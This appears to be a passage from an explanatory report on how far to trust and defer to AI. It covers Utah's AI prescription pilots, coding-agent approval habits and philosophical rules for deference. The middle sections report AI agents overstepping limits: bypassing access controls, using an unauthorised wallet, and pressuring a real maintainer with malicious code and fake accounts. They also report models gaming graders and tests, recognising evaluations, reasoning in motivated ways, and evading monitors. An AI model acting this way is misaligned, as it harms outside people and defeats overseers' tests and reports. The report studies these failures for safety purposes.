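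The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals under the pilot. The state has already promised not to discipline the named prescriber, so if the company could also disclaim responsibility, a patient harmed by a bad renewal might have no one to hold to account.

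Even with better terms, the law is unsettled. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out whether a company behind a medical AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which would help pay a successful claim, but a patient would still have to prove that somebody was legally at fault.

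### Wider scope and licences for AI

Mello has also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change an AI tool substantially after a health system has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the tool first faced. She made this argument in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, according to TechTarget. She has since joined the advisory group for Utah's healthcare pilots.

Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had left out all injectable drugs for safety but would like to add some diabetes and weight-loss injections once the system has proved reliable. Thousands of good decisions about tablets would be only modest evidence that it could handle injections, since they wouldn't show that the software asks the right questions about them. As a safeguard, the agreement bars Doctronic from renewing drugs outside the list and requires the AI director's written approval for any change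 to its plan. Mello's warning applies more to changes that don't affect the list, such as a new underlying model.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing clinical AI. In *Health Affairs*, he argued that as these tools increasingly do clinicians' work, medicine needs common standards for deciding when they are ready to practise. Licensing could solve several of Utah's problems. Companies would face the same published test, and a board could suspend a licence without renegotiating a contract.

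Utah is considering something similar. The state's slides describe a "physician licensure" model in which the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate an AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterwards. The alternatives include keeping AI under a collaborating physician and requiring evidence from structured clinical trials.

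Licensing an AI differs from licensing a doctor in some important ways. A new doctor who passes her exams has also shown a general ability to notice when something is strange and ask for help, and the exams rely on that ability. An AI might pass the same exams and still fail on an ordinary case for reasons no examiner thought to test. A company can also replace its model overnight, which can't happen with a doctor. A licence for an AI would therefore have to name the version and the tasks it covers, and a large change to either would require a new test.

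### The October 2026 pilots

Utah has since approved three more pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The new work includes acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Utah's pilots include those by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

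A health system could give evaluators access to patients' records before and after a decision, which Doctronic's pilot has lacked. But the state approved these pilots before Doctronic's had produced evidence about unsupervised renewals, so the expansion can't be justified by a record of safe autonomy. It is easier to defend as a way to collect evidence, provided each new system starts under full review and builds its own record.

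Doctronic may run out of time before it reaches phase three. Its original 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, and the agreement allows a single extension of up to 12 more. In August, after seven months, it was still in a phase meant for 250 patients. If a lack of patients was the reason, the next 1,000 would take more than two years at the same pace, and the pilot would end before phase three even with the longest extension. Doctronic could get there sooner by attracting patients faster. The state could also shorten phase two, but would lose some of the 1,000 reviews that make it the stronger test.

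## AI agents that write and run code

Programmers who use AI coding agents mostly decide for themselves when to stop checking the agents' actions in advance, often by changing one setting. In Utah, by contrast, officials decide when doctors can stop checking prescription renewals in advance.

### What a developer approves

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, change them and run commands on a computer. Suppose a developer asks one to find out why an online shop charges some customers tax twice. The agent searches the code, opens the file that calculates tax, changes a line, runs the shop's tests and reads the results. If a test fails, it tries something else. Each tool use is a separate action, and one request can lead to hundreds.

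Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before every file change and command by default. Developers can also turn on automatic approval. Even a careful developer may not see everything she is approving, because a one-line command can start a program that changes thousands of files.

The earlier inequality can be used to decide which requests are worth reading. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour and she needs 15 seconds per request, reading each one costs about 42 cents. Suppose one file change in 100 contains a mistake that would cost $10 to fix later, and she catches 60% of these mistakes. Reading a file change then saves six cents on average, which is less than it costs. But if one command in 10,000 would destroy customer data worth $100,000, and she catches the same share, reading a command saves $6 on average.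 She should therefore read the commands and approve the file changes without reading them.

Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. As with doctors' overrides of drug alerts, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention.

### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

The best data on these habits come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers analysed Claude Code sessions and 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, they could follow users over time and count "turns", the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

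| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

People who trust an agent to act without asking also interrupt it more. Anthropic attributes this to a difference in how they supervise it. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing permission, but someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent.

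This change alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose all users, however experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. With automatic approval in 20% of sessions, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. With automatic approval in 40% of sessions, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. These rates match Anthropic's two figures, even though no user in the example has become more watchful. The real difference between the two ways of working is probably smaller than in this example, so something else may have changed too. Experienced users might give the agent harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in.

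Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but many interruptions are not attempts to catch errors. Users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone.

Interruptions per turn can also rise while supervision per action falls. If a new user's turns contain 10 actions and an experienced user's contain 30, interruptions per 100 actions drop from 0.5 to 0.3. An interruption may also come too late, since the agent has already started work. This matters little for a file change that the developer can undo. Only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

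### Trust, habit or different users

Some of Anthropic's data fit the idea that Claude Code earned its users' trust. Among the company's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these users worked for the company that makes the agent, and the researchers used Claude to judge whether each task had succeeded.

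Habit could explain part of the change among ordinary users. Everyone starts with manual approval, and it takes time to discover the setting that turns it off and to get tired of approving each action. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may just be adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

The experienced users may also be a different mix of people from the new users. Among 100 new users, for example, 20 might always use automatic approval and 80 never. If 50 of those 80 stopped using the product and everyone else stayed, the share using automatic approval would double to 40% without anyone changing their mind. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and probably differed from other users at the start.

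To tell these explanations apart, researchers could observe the same people after the agent makes a serious mistake or the company replaces the model. If their trust depends on the record, they should go back to checking more. One result suggests that many don't. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic reasonably concludes that better models weren't the only cause. One would also expect smooth growth if users transferred their trust to each new model without first checking it more closely.

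Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At that rate, it makes sense to let an agent try a task as long as its work is checked.

Anthropic has since introduced auto mode, in which a second AI system checks whether each action is destructive before it runs. The programmer Simon Willison considers this better than constantly asking people to approve actions, because they stop paying attention. He also notes that auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases, according to Anthropic's figures. Developers who use auto mode give authority to the reviewing system as well as the agent, so they need a track record for both.

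### OpenAI's published cases

Most of a coding agent's record comes from tasks it can complete in the way the user expects. These tasks don't show what the agent does when the permitted method is blocked, and OpenAI has published several cases in which its agents bypassed the block.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases of misbehaviour by 16 October 2026. In one, a government website refused a request from an internal model doing a research task. The model then got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used it to make a payment. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they should be doing this, but continued.

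Four of the cases took place in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September, so an assessor who reviewed the June record in July would have missed those three. She also couldn't calculate an error rate from the 19 cases, because that requires the number of comparable tasks in which an agent behaved well.

A long list of incidents may mean that a company has looked harder for them than its competitors have, so customers who simply counted published incidents would reward companies for not looking. Disclosure is also partly voluntary. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who says that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events.

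### Mythos 5 before and after July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a more serious incident in July 2026 during a hacking exercise. Several models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters for the tests. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

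Nine of those ten runs were among only 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had a good record before this. At its release, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. It also appeared to behave better in general than other companies' models. But in the same assessment, it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Someone reading that record could have partly anticipated the kind of failure, but not how bad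 it could be.

Anthropic also studied four incidents from its own hacking exercises, in which Claude models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. Millions of ordinary coding tasks couldn't have filled that gap, because an agent has little reason to misbehave when it can complete the task honestly.

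Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond what was allowed in about one run in five. Both figures can be correct, because the model had little opportunity to do anything comparable in most of the transcripts. The first figure is therefore a very poor basis for deciding what the model could do with open internet access and an impossible task.

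Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right for most coding work, and years of good results on small bug fixes are still good evidence that an agent will handle similar fixes well. However, OpenAI's hospital-data case began with a research task, so an agent can respond badly to an obstacle without being told to hack anything.

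### Asking the model and watching it act

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the case as important beyond testing because agents increasingly work on long tasks without supervision. In the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues describe how they replayed the case.

During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on, with another system imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

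With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5's output more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside its task. When the researchers let the model continue working, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. After they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, including some from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

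Asking an agent what it should do is a poor substitute for checking its record. Mythos 5 might have correctly answered written questions about respecting the limits of a task.

Its reasoning during the task was also unreliable. The model often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers use such assistants too, so the file shouldn't have affected the model's view of whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning".

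People can make a similar mistake when they classify an incident. In July, Anthropic described its own cases as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The company later decided that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what it wrote. If a hospital accepted an AI's explanation of each error, it could end up recording many errors as honest misunderstandings even when they had other causes.

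### When a model recognises a test

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether Mythos 5 was an isolated case. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to try another approach. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and what it wrote when it didn't.

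| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
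| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

Two models had perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's is much less reassuring than it looks. The model refrained from attacking mostly because it predicted that the attack would be difficult, and its more capable successors attacked more often. A clean record that results from a lack of ability may end as soon as the system improves.

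Opus 5.5's score raises a different doubt because Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising tests.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and tests that it recognises provide no evidence about its conduct elsewhere. If it recognises a share r of n tests and never fails, the rule of three becomes

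upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

Three hundred tests without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 1%. If the model recognised 90% of them as tests, only 30 would count, and the upper bound would rise to about 10%. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But assessors can't assume that without evidence, and they can't measure how often a model recognises tests just by counting its remarks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 didn't always say when it was aware of being tested. In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model it tried could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

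Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that attacks a target it correctly believes is simulated may not attack a real one. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Even so, the attacks were outside its instructions. Mythos 5 had also called a real person simulated, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence of a problem.

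### Learning to please a grader

Companies train models partly by grading their work, often automatically, and making highly graded behaviour more likely. A model can learn from this to do what earns high grades, even when the user wants something else. This *reward-seeking* is hard to spot because the behaviour that earns high grades is usually what the user wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues, describes a way to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or to do what its users or developers want. If researchers convince a model that its grader prefers a certain style of code and the model starts writing in that style, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. So the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained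 them on invented documents, which taught them that the grader wanted one thing and the user or developer wanted the opposite. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

Those versions of o3 had no safety training, and the model is now old, so the result doesn't show how much current agents do this. But it helps explain why a high score can be misleading. Suppose an automatic grader is right on 980 tasks out of 1,000 and rewards the wrong result on the other 20. An agent that always does what the user wants scores 980. An agent that always does what the grader rewards scores 1,000, and an employer who compares the scores will give that agent more authority.

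OpenAI's hospital-data case shows how this could happen. Forlini reports that an automated grader didn't consistently flag the model's misconduct and marked some of its answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's training may have rewarded successful cheating in this way, making the model more likely to cheat again. The grader can also misbehave. In a case from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

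Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples in training, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the grading didn't directly reward them.

### Records that belong to one model

Whether AI is trustworthy enough for a job depends heavily on the model. In AISI's simulations, the attack rates of five Anthropic models ranged from 0% to 60%, so a good experience with one of a company's models is weak evidence about another.

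A clean record on one kind of misconduct is also weak evidence about other kinds. An agent that never attacks outsiders may still cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Every model that UK AISI had tested for cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably report it when asked.

Models can also change faster than anyone can build up a long record. Suppose a company releases a new one every two weeks. The clinic that handles a hundred renewals a day would need 30 days to complete 3,000, so a clinic that always switched to the newest model would never finish the count. (Driverless cars have the same problem with software versions.)

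An older model's record can be a bad guide to how its successor will behave. The clinic could keep the old model until the new one had proved itself, which is usually sensible, but with the models in AISI's simulations that would have meant keeping Mythos 5, which attacked in 60% of runs, over Mythos 5.1, which attacked in 0.3%. At OpenAI, the rate rose from 0% to 7% and then to 32% over three models. Running the same difficult tests on the old and new models before switching is faster than waiting for a new record, though it brings back the problem of models that recognise tests.

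### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, asks the model to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even over its other ethical aims. Anthropic reasons that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone knowing. The company says it intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

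These two commitments are compatible because a model can receive permission to do more without getting permission to resist correction. A developer might let an agent change any file in a project, for example, and still expect it to stop when she tells it to. If the agent's values are good, she loses a little work when she is wrong to stop it. If its values are bad and nobody has noticed, her ability to stop it may be the only protection left.

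The constitution gives no error rate or number of cases that would justify more autonomy, so it is closer to Utah's promise of "consistent safety" than to the FAA's limits on engine shutdowns. It also describes what Anthropic wants from a model, which isn't evidence that training has succeeded. Mythos 5 attacked real people in AISI's exercise six months after the constitution appeared.

### Monitors, varied tests and a model's internals

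Developers can supplement an agent's track record by monitoring the agent during real work, testing it in more varied situations and studying what happens inside the model. Anthropic tried all three on its own incidents, with mixed results.

Its newest monitors, which check an agent's actions as they happen and can block them, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The system behind auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model had written that everything was simulated and the monitor treated that as true. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake. Written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors. Fortune reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals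 about possible misbehaviour.

A monitor that blocks an agent's harmful actions also makes the agent's record look better than its conduct, which is the masking that Azevedo described. A company should therefore count blocked attempts as well as actual harm.

Researchers can rerun an AI agent from the same point in a task to see whether it makes the same decision, which they can't do with a pilot or a judge. During one of the exercises, an internal Anthropic model broke into outside systems but stopped when it identified them as real. An ordinary track record would show a bad run that ended in good judgement. But when researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the good ending was probably luck. Replaying a few incidents this way can be more informative than recording thousands of routine tasks.

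Tests can also cover situations that a normal track record lacks. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include an exercise with no permitted solution. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. AISI's rates for those two newer models were 1% or lower. The two sets of scenarios differed, and the gap is so large that neither figure should be treated as the models' general rate of misconduct.

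Studying a model's internals could eventually help with the hardest problem, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, but the evidence so far is modest. Anthropic's analysis "weakly suggested" that some of what Mythos 5 wrote about being in a simulation was more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Such evidence may justify examining a model more closely, but it isn't enough to rule out this problem.

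In the meantime, developers can limit the harm from mistakes. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A developer can similarly give an agent a copy of the code, with no customer data and no access to outside systems, and let it work there without approving each step. She then needs to review the result carefully before it leaves the copy, but that single review replaces hundreds of hurried approvals.

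## Proposed rules for how far to defer

Developers who let a coding agent act without approval mostly follow their own habits. Philosophers, economists and engineers have proposed general rules for such choices, and a hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. An AI and a doctor each judged the same 1,000 repeat prescriptions, and later checks showed that the AI was right 990 times and the doctor 950 times. On the next prescription, the AI recommends renewal and the doctor wants to stop the drug.

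### Who is right when they disagree

On a yes-or-no question, two judges disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If the AI and the doctor were both wrong on k of the 1,000 prescriptions, the AI was right in this share of their disagreements:

(50 − k) / (60 − 2k)

The AI was right in 83% of their disagreements if it and the doctor never made the same mistake, and in 100% if the doctor also made all ten of the AI's mistakes. The AI is therefore more likely to be right in a typical disagreement, though perhaps by less than its 99% accuracy suggests. From here on, we assume they never made the same mistake, so they disagreed 60 times and the AI was right in 50.

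Those totals can still mislead about a particular patient. Suppose 12 of the 60 disagreements involved a recent kidney test that only the doctor had seen, and the doctor was right in nine of them. The AI was then right in 47 of the other 48. Someone who followed the doctor on the kidney cases and the AI on the rest would have made four mistakes in 1,000, compared with ten for someone who always followed the AI. But this exception is based on only 12 cases, and nine out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 95%.

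How far to defer also depends on the cost of each mistake. If a wrong renewal costs $10,000 and needlessly stopping the drug costs $500, renewing as the AI recommends has an expected cost of about $1,670, and stopping as the doctor recommends has one of about $420. The clinic should stop the drug, even though the AI is probably right.

Real disagreements are often closer than the invented ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of its disagreements with people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that human committees and an AI were almost equally accurate on AI safety questions, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but erred on different ones. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored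 more than ten percentage points higher than either. A practical method for choosing between their answers improved accuracy only a little, so it is much easier to show that two judges have different strengths than to use those strengths.

### Letting an authority replace one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for full deference in some cases, a view known as preemption, which she summarises in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). If I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, their belief should replace my other reasons on the question, not just be added to them. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* explains, if they had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe that instead. Zagzebski counts satnavs and thermometers as authorities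 of this kind, so an AI could presumably be one.

Her main argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who considered an adviser with a better record at picking shares. In the invented case, a doctor who always defers to the AI gets 990 prescriptions right. If he compromises by insisting on his own view in a random half of the disagreements, his total falls to 970, halfway to the 950 he would get by always insisting.

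That argument is strong when the doctor can't tell in which disagreements he is likely to be right. It fails if he has noticed the pattern in the kidney cases, because he can then beat the AI's record by using a reason he would have to set aside under preemption. A defender could reply that the AI is not an authority on patients with recent kidney tests, but the doctor needs to use his own reasons to discover that.

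The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a person can also suspend judgement instead of choosing a belief. If the doctor did this in all 60 disagreements, his remaining 940 answers would all be correct. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also advise suspending judgement, and that following the authority is still the best policy. She accepts that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than gaining true ones may reasonably withhold belief more often. This is the closest her view comes to weighing severity, but it concerns belief, and a clinic has to do something about a patient whose tablets run out tomorrow.

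If conditions change, the doctor has to judge again whether the AI is more reliable than he is. Authority can also weaken over time. Zagzebski, writing about members of the Catholic Church, says that someone who often rejects particular teachings after reflection will come to doubt that the Church is generally more likely to be right. She doesn't say how many failures this takes, and a person who has stopped weighing his own reasons may be slow to notice them.

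### Choosing between experts without being one

The patient is in a harder position than the doctor because she can't judge the medical arguments at all. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice like her could reasonably choose between two experts. He thought their past records might be the best evidence available, but he raised the problem that a novice who can't answer the questions herself apparently can't tell whether the experts answered them correctly.

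Goldman's solution was that many questions become easier to answer with time. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right town can see whether the prediction was right. A patient can similarly see whether a treatment worked. This helps less with repeat prescriptions, since a patient may stay well despite a bad renewal. Goldman also admitted that novices often can't get an expert's record. A juror listening to two expert witnesses, for example, has no chance to look up their records.

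The patient could ask more experts, but Goldman showed that the number who agree proves little by itself, because a follower who would agree with his leader whether the leader was right or wrong adds no evidence. In the invented case, the odds are 5 to 1 that the AI is right, or 83%. If a second doctor, also right 95% of the time and fully independent, sides with the first, the chance that the AI is right falls to 21%. If the second doctor only repeats what the first told her, it stays at 83%.

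Most second opinions probably fall between these extremes. When Berger and colleagues used a second person to settle disagreements, that person sided against the AI 29% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, a second doctor's objection would lower the chance that the AI was right only to about 76%.

In their data, a person and the AI first judged each case separately, and a second person decided only if they disagreed. This was still more accurate than the usual arrangement of showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points in all ten datasets. It wouldn't necessarily help in the invented example, where the AI makes 990 correct decisions. Independent second doctors would raise that number to about 997, but doctors who performed like the people in these datasets would lower it to about 980.

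Goldman also advised novices to consider experts' interests. He cited research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient should likewise be careful with an AI's record if its vendor compiled it. Goldman's advice concerns whom to believe, so it doesn't address how bad a mistake would be or how many failures should make a novice stop trusting an expert.

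### Keeping one's own evidence

Some philosophers deny that accuracy can make an AI an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, and denies that people are obliged to rely on a highly accurate one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) accepts that some systems could be authorities, but argues that the standard objections to preemption are even stronger for them.

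Any authority may overlook something that a non-expert knows. Lange thinks an AI's strong record and hidden reasoning encourage people to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Preemption can also keep people trusting a bad authority. An AI may make this worse by shaping what its users see, and it gives few of the signs of trouble, such as hesitation, that people look for in a human expert. Finally, preemption requires people to give up their own reasons, an idea that *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) had already criticised for human authorities. A doctor who gives up his own reasons in favour of an AI's unexplained answer has no medical reasons left for his decision.

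Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is one weighty reason among others. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference if

- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the AI,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

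The kidney test clearly meets the last condition, so the doctor should reconsider. Without the test, the answer depends on whether a doctor who is right 95% of the time is "comparably reliable" to an AI that is right 99% of the time, and Lange doesn't say how close the two records have to be. If the doctor is comparably reliable, every disagreement suspends deference, and Lange gives no method for deciding what to do next. Otherwise the doctor should defer, as Zagzebski would advise. Lange's last condition also carries the risk Meehl described in his broken-leg argument, that people see far more exceptions than there are.

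The view handles changed conditions better than preemption does because it limits the AI's authority to the area where people have tested it. Recurring errors can also end deference, though Lange doesn't say how many it takes or how the AI could regain its authority. Lange says that high-stakes work justifies stricter standards of reliability, but none of the four conditions covers the severity of errors, so a fatal error counts the same as a trivial one under the rule.

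Lange's rule is also demanding. He concedes that few current systems would qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and some means for users to detect the four conditions. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close. He also argues that doctors who have to look out for exceptions will keep their skills. That is plausible, but the radiologists and endoscopists described earlier remained responsible for their decisions, and this didn't reliably keep them alert or maintain their skills.

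### Authority that moves with the evidence

The philosophers mostly treat deference as a choice between yes and no. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns it into a number, α, between 0 and 1. An organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated reference process:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

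If the AI would put 80% of a fund in shares, the reference process would put in 40%, and α is 0.25, then 50% of the fund goes into shares.

To set α, the organisation tracks its beliefs about hidden conditions, such as whether the market is calm or in crisis. It also records both recommendations, the AI's past reliability and stated confidence, and a measure of risk. Each period, it predicts the probability of each condition from its previous beliefs, multiplies this by the AI's probability for that condition, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If it expected a 60% chance of a calm market and the AI gives 80%, the updated probability is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or 86%.

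The measure of risk, which Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, is

uncertainty × (1 + instability) × expected loss

Uncertainty is highest when all conditions seem equally likely, and instability measures how much beliefs have just changed. The organisation then chooses the α that gives the best expected return, now and later, after subtracting several penalties. One penalty is α times Belief-at-Risk, so uncertainty carries a larger penalty when the AI has more authority. Others apply to risky actions, departures from the reference recommendation and the work of intervening.

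An AI can't gain authority in this model just by reporting more confidence. In one test, Dixon raised the AI's stated confidence from 3% to 23% and changed nothing else, and α stayed at 0.761. The principle is sensible, but the test could hardly have come out differently, because the confidence score isn't used to calculate returns and penalties.

Overconfident probabilities can still distort Belief-at-Risk. Suppose two conditions seem equally likely and one of them would cost $10,000. Belief-at-Risk is about 1,720 if the AI gives the safe condition a probability of 80%, but only about 13 if it gives 99%. An AI that exaggerates its probabilities could therefore earn more authority, unless the record of its reliability corrects for this.

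Dixon's evidence comes from simulated markets and from historical market data combined with stored AI outputs, some of which he deliberately degraded. As he restored the quality of the AI's evidence, the model raised α from 0.26 to 0.76, as it was designed to. But the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. In a separate test with highly reliable AI outputs, the AI alone had a Sharpe ratio of 1.56, compared with 0.39 for the model.

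The model was more useful when the AI was bad. In simulations of a fragile AI, the average worst fall in value was 12.5% under the model and 35% for the AI alone, although it was 12% for the reference process, which used no AI. Dixon also compared the model with five simpler policies and ranked it first overall, but half of that ranking came from a score that penalises much the same things as the model does. On investment performance, the model only tied with a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

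Averaging works for investments, but a clinic must either renew a prescription or not. If it instead followed the AI in a random five sixths of the disagreements, it would get about 983 decisions right, seven fewer than if it always followed the AI. The model takes severity into account, but Belief-at-Risk uses an average loss, which gives a rare disaster no extra weight. Changed conditions lower α if they unsettle the organisation's beliefs. The AI's authority falls automatically when the evidence worsens, and can rise again without anyone's approval.

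### How authority changes people's effort

Dixon's model assumes the reference process stays equally good however much authority the AI has. That may be wrong if the reference is a doctor. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who has both an AI and a human worker. The AI finds the best choice with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. The worker's chance of finding a good choice equals his effort, which he dislikes exerting.

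The worker tries less hard when the AI has authority, because his own answer then matters only if the AI finds none. In one simple version of the model, his effort is 1 − E. If he and the employer want the same thing, the chance of a good decision is

E + (1 − E)²

| AI finds the answer | Worker's effort | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |
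| 99% | 1% | 99.01% |

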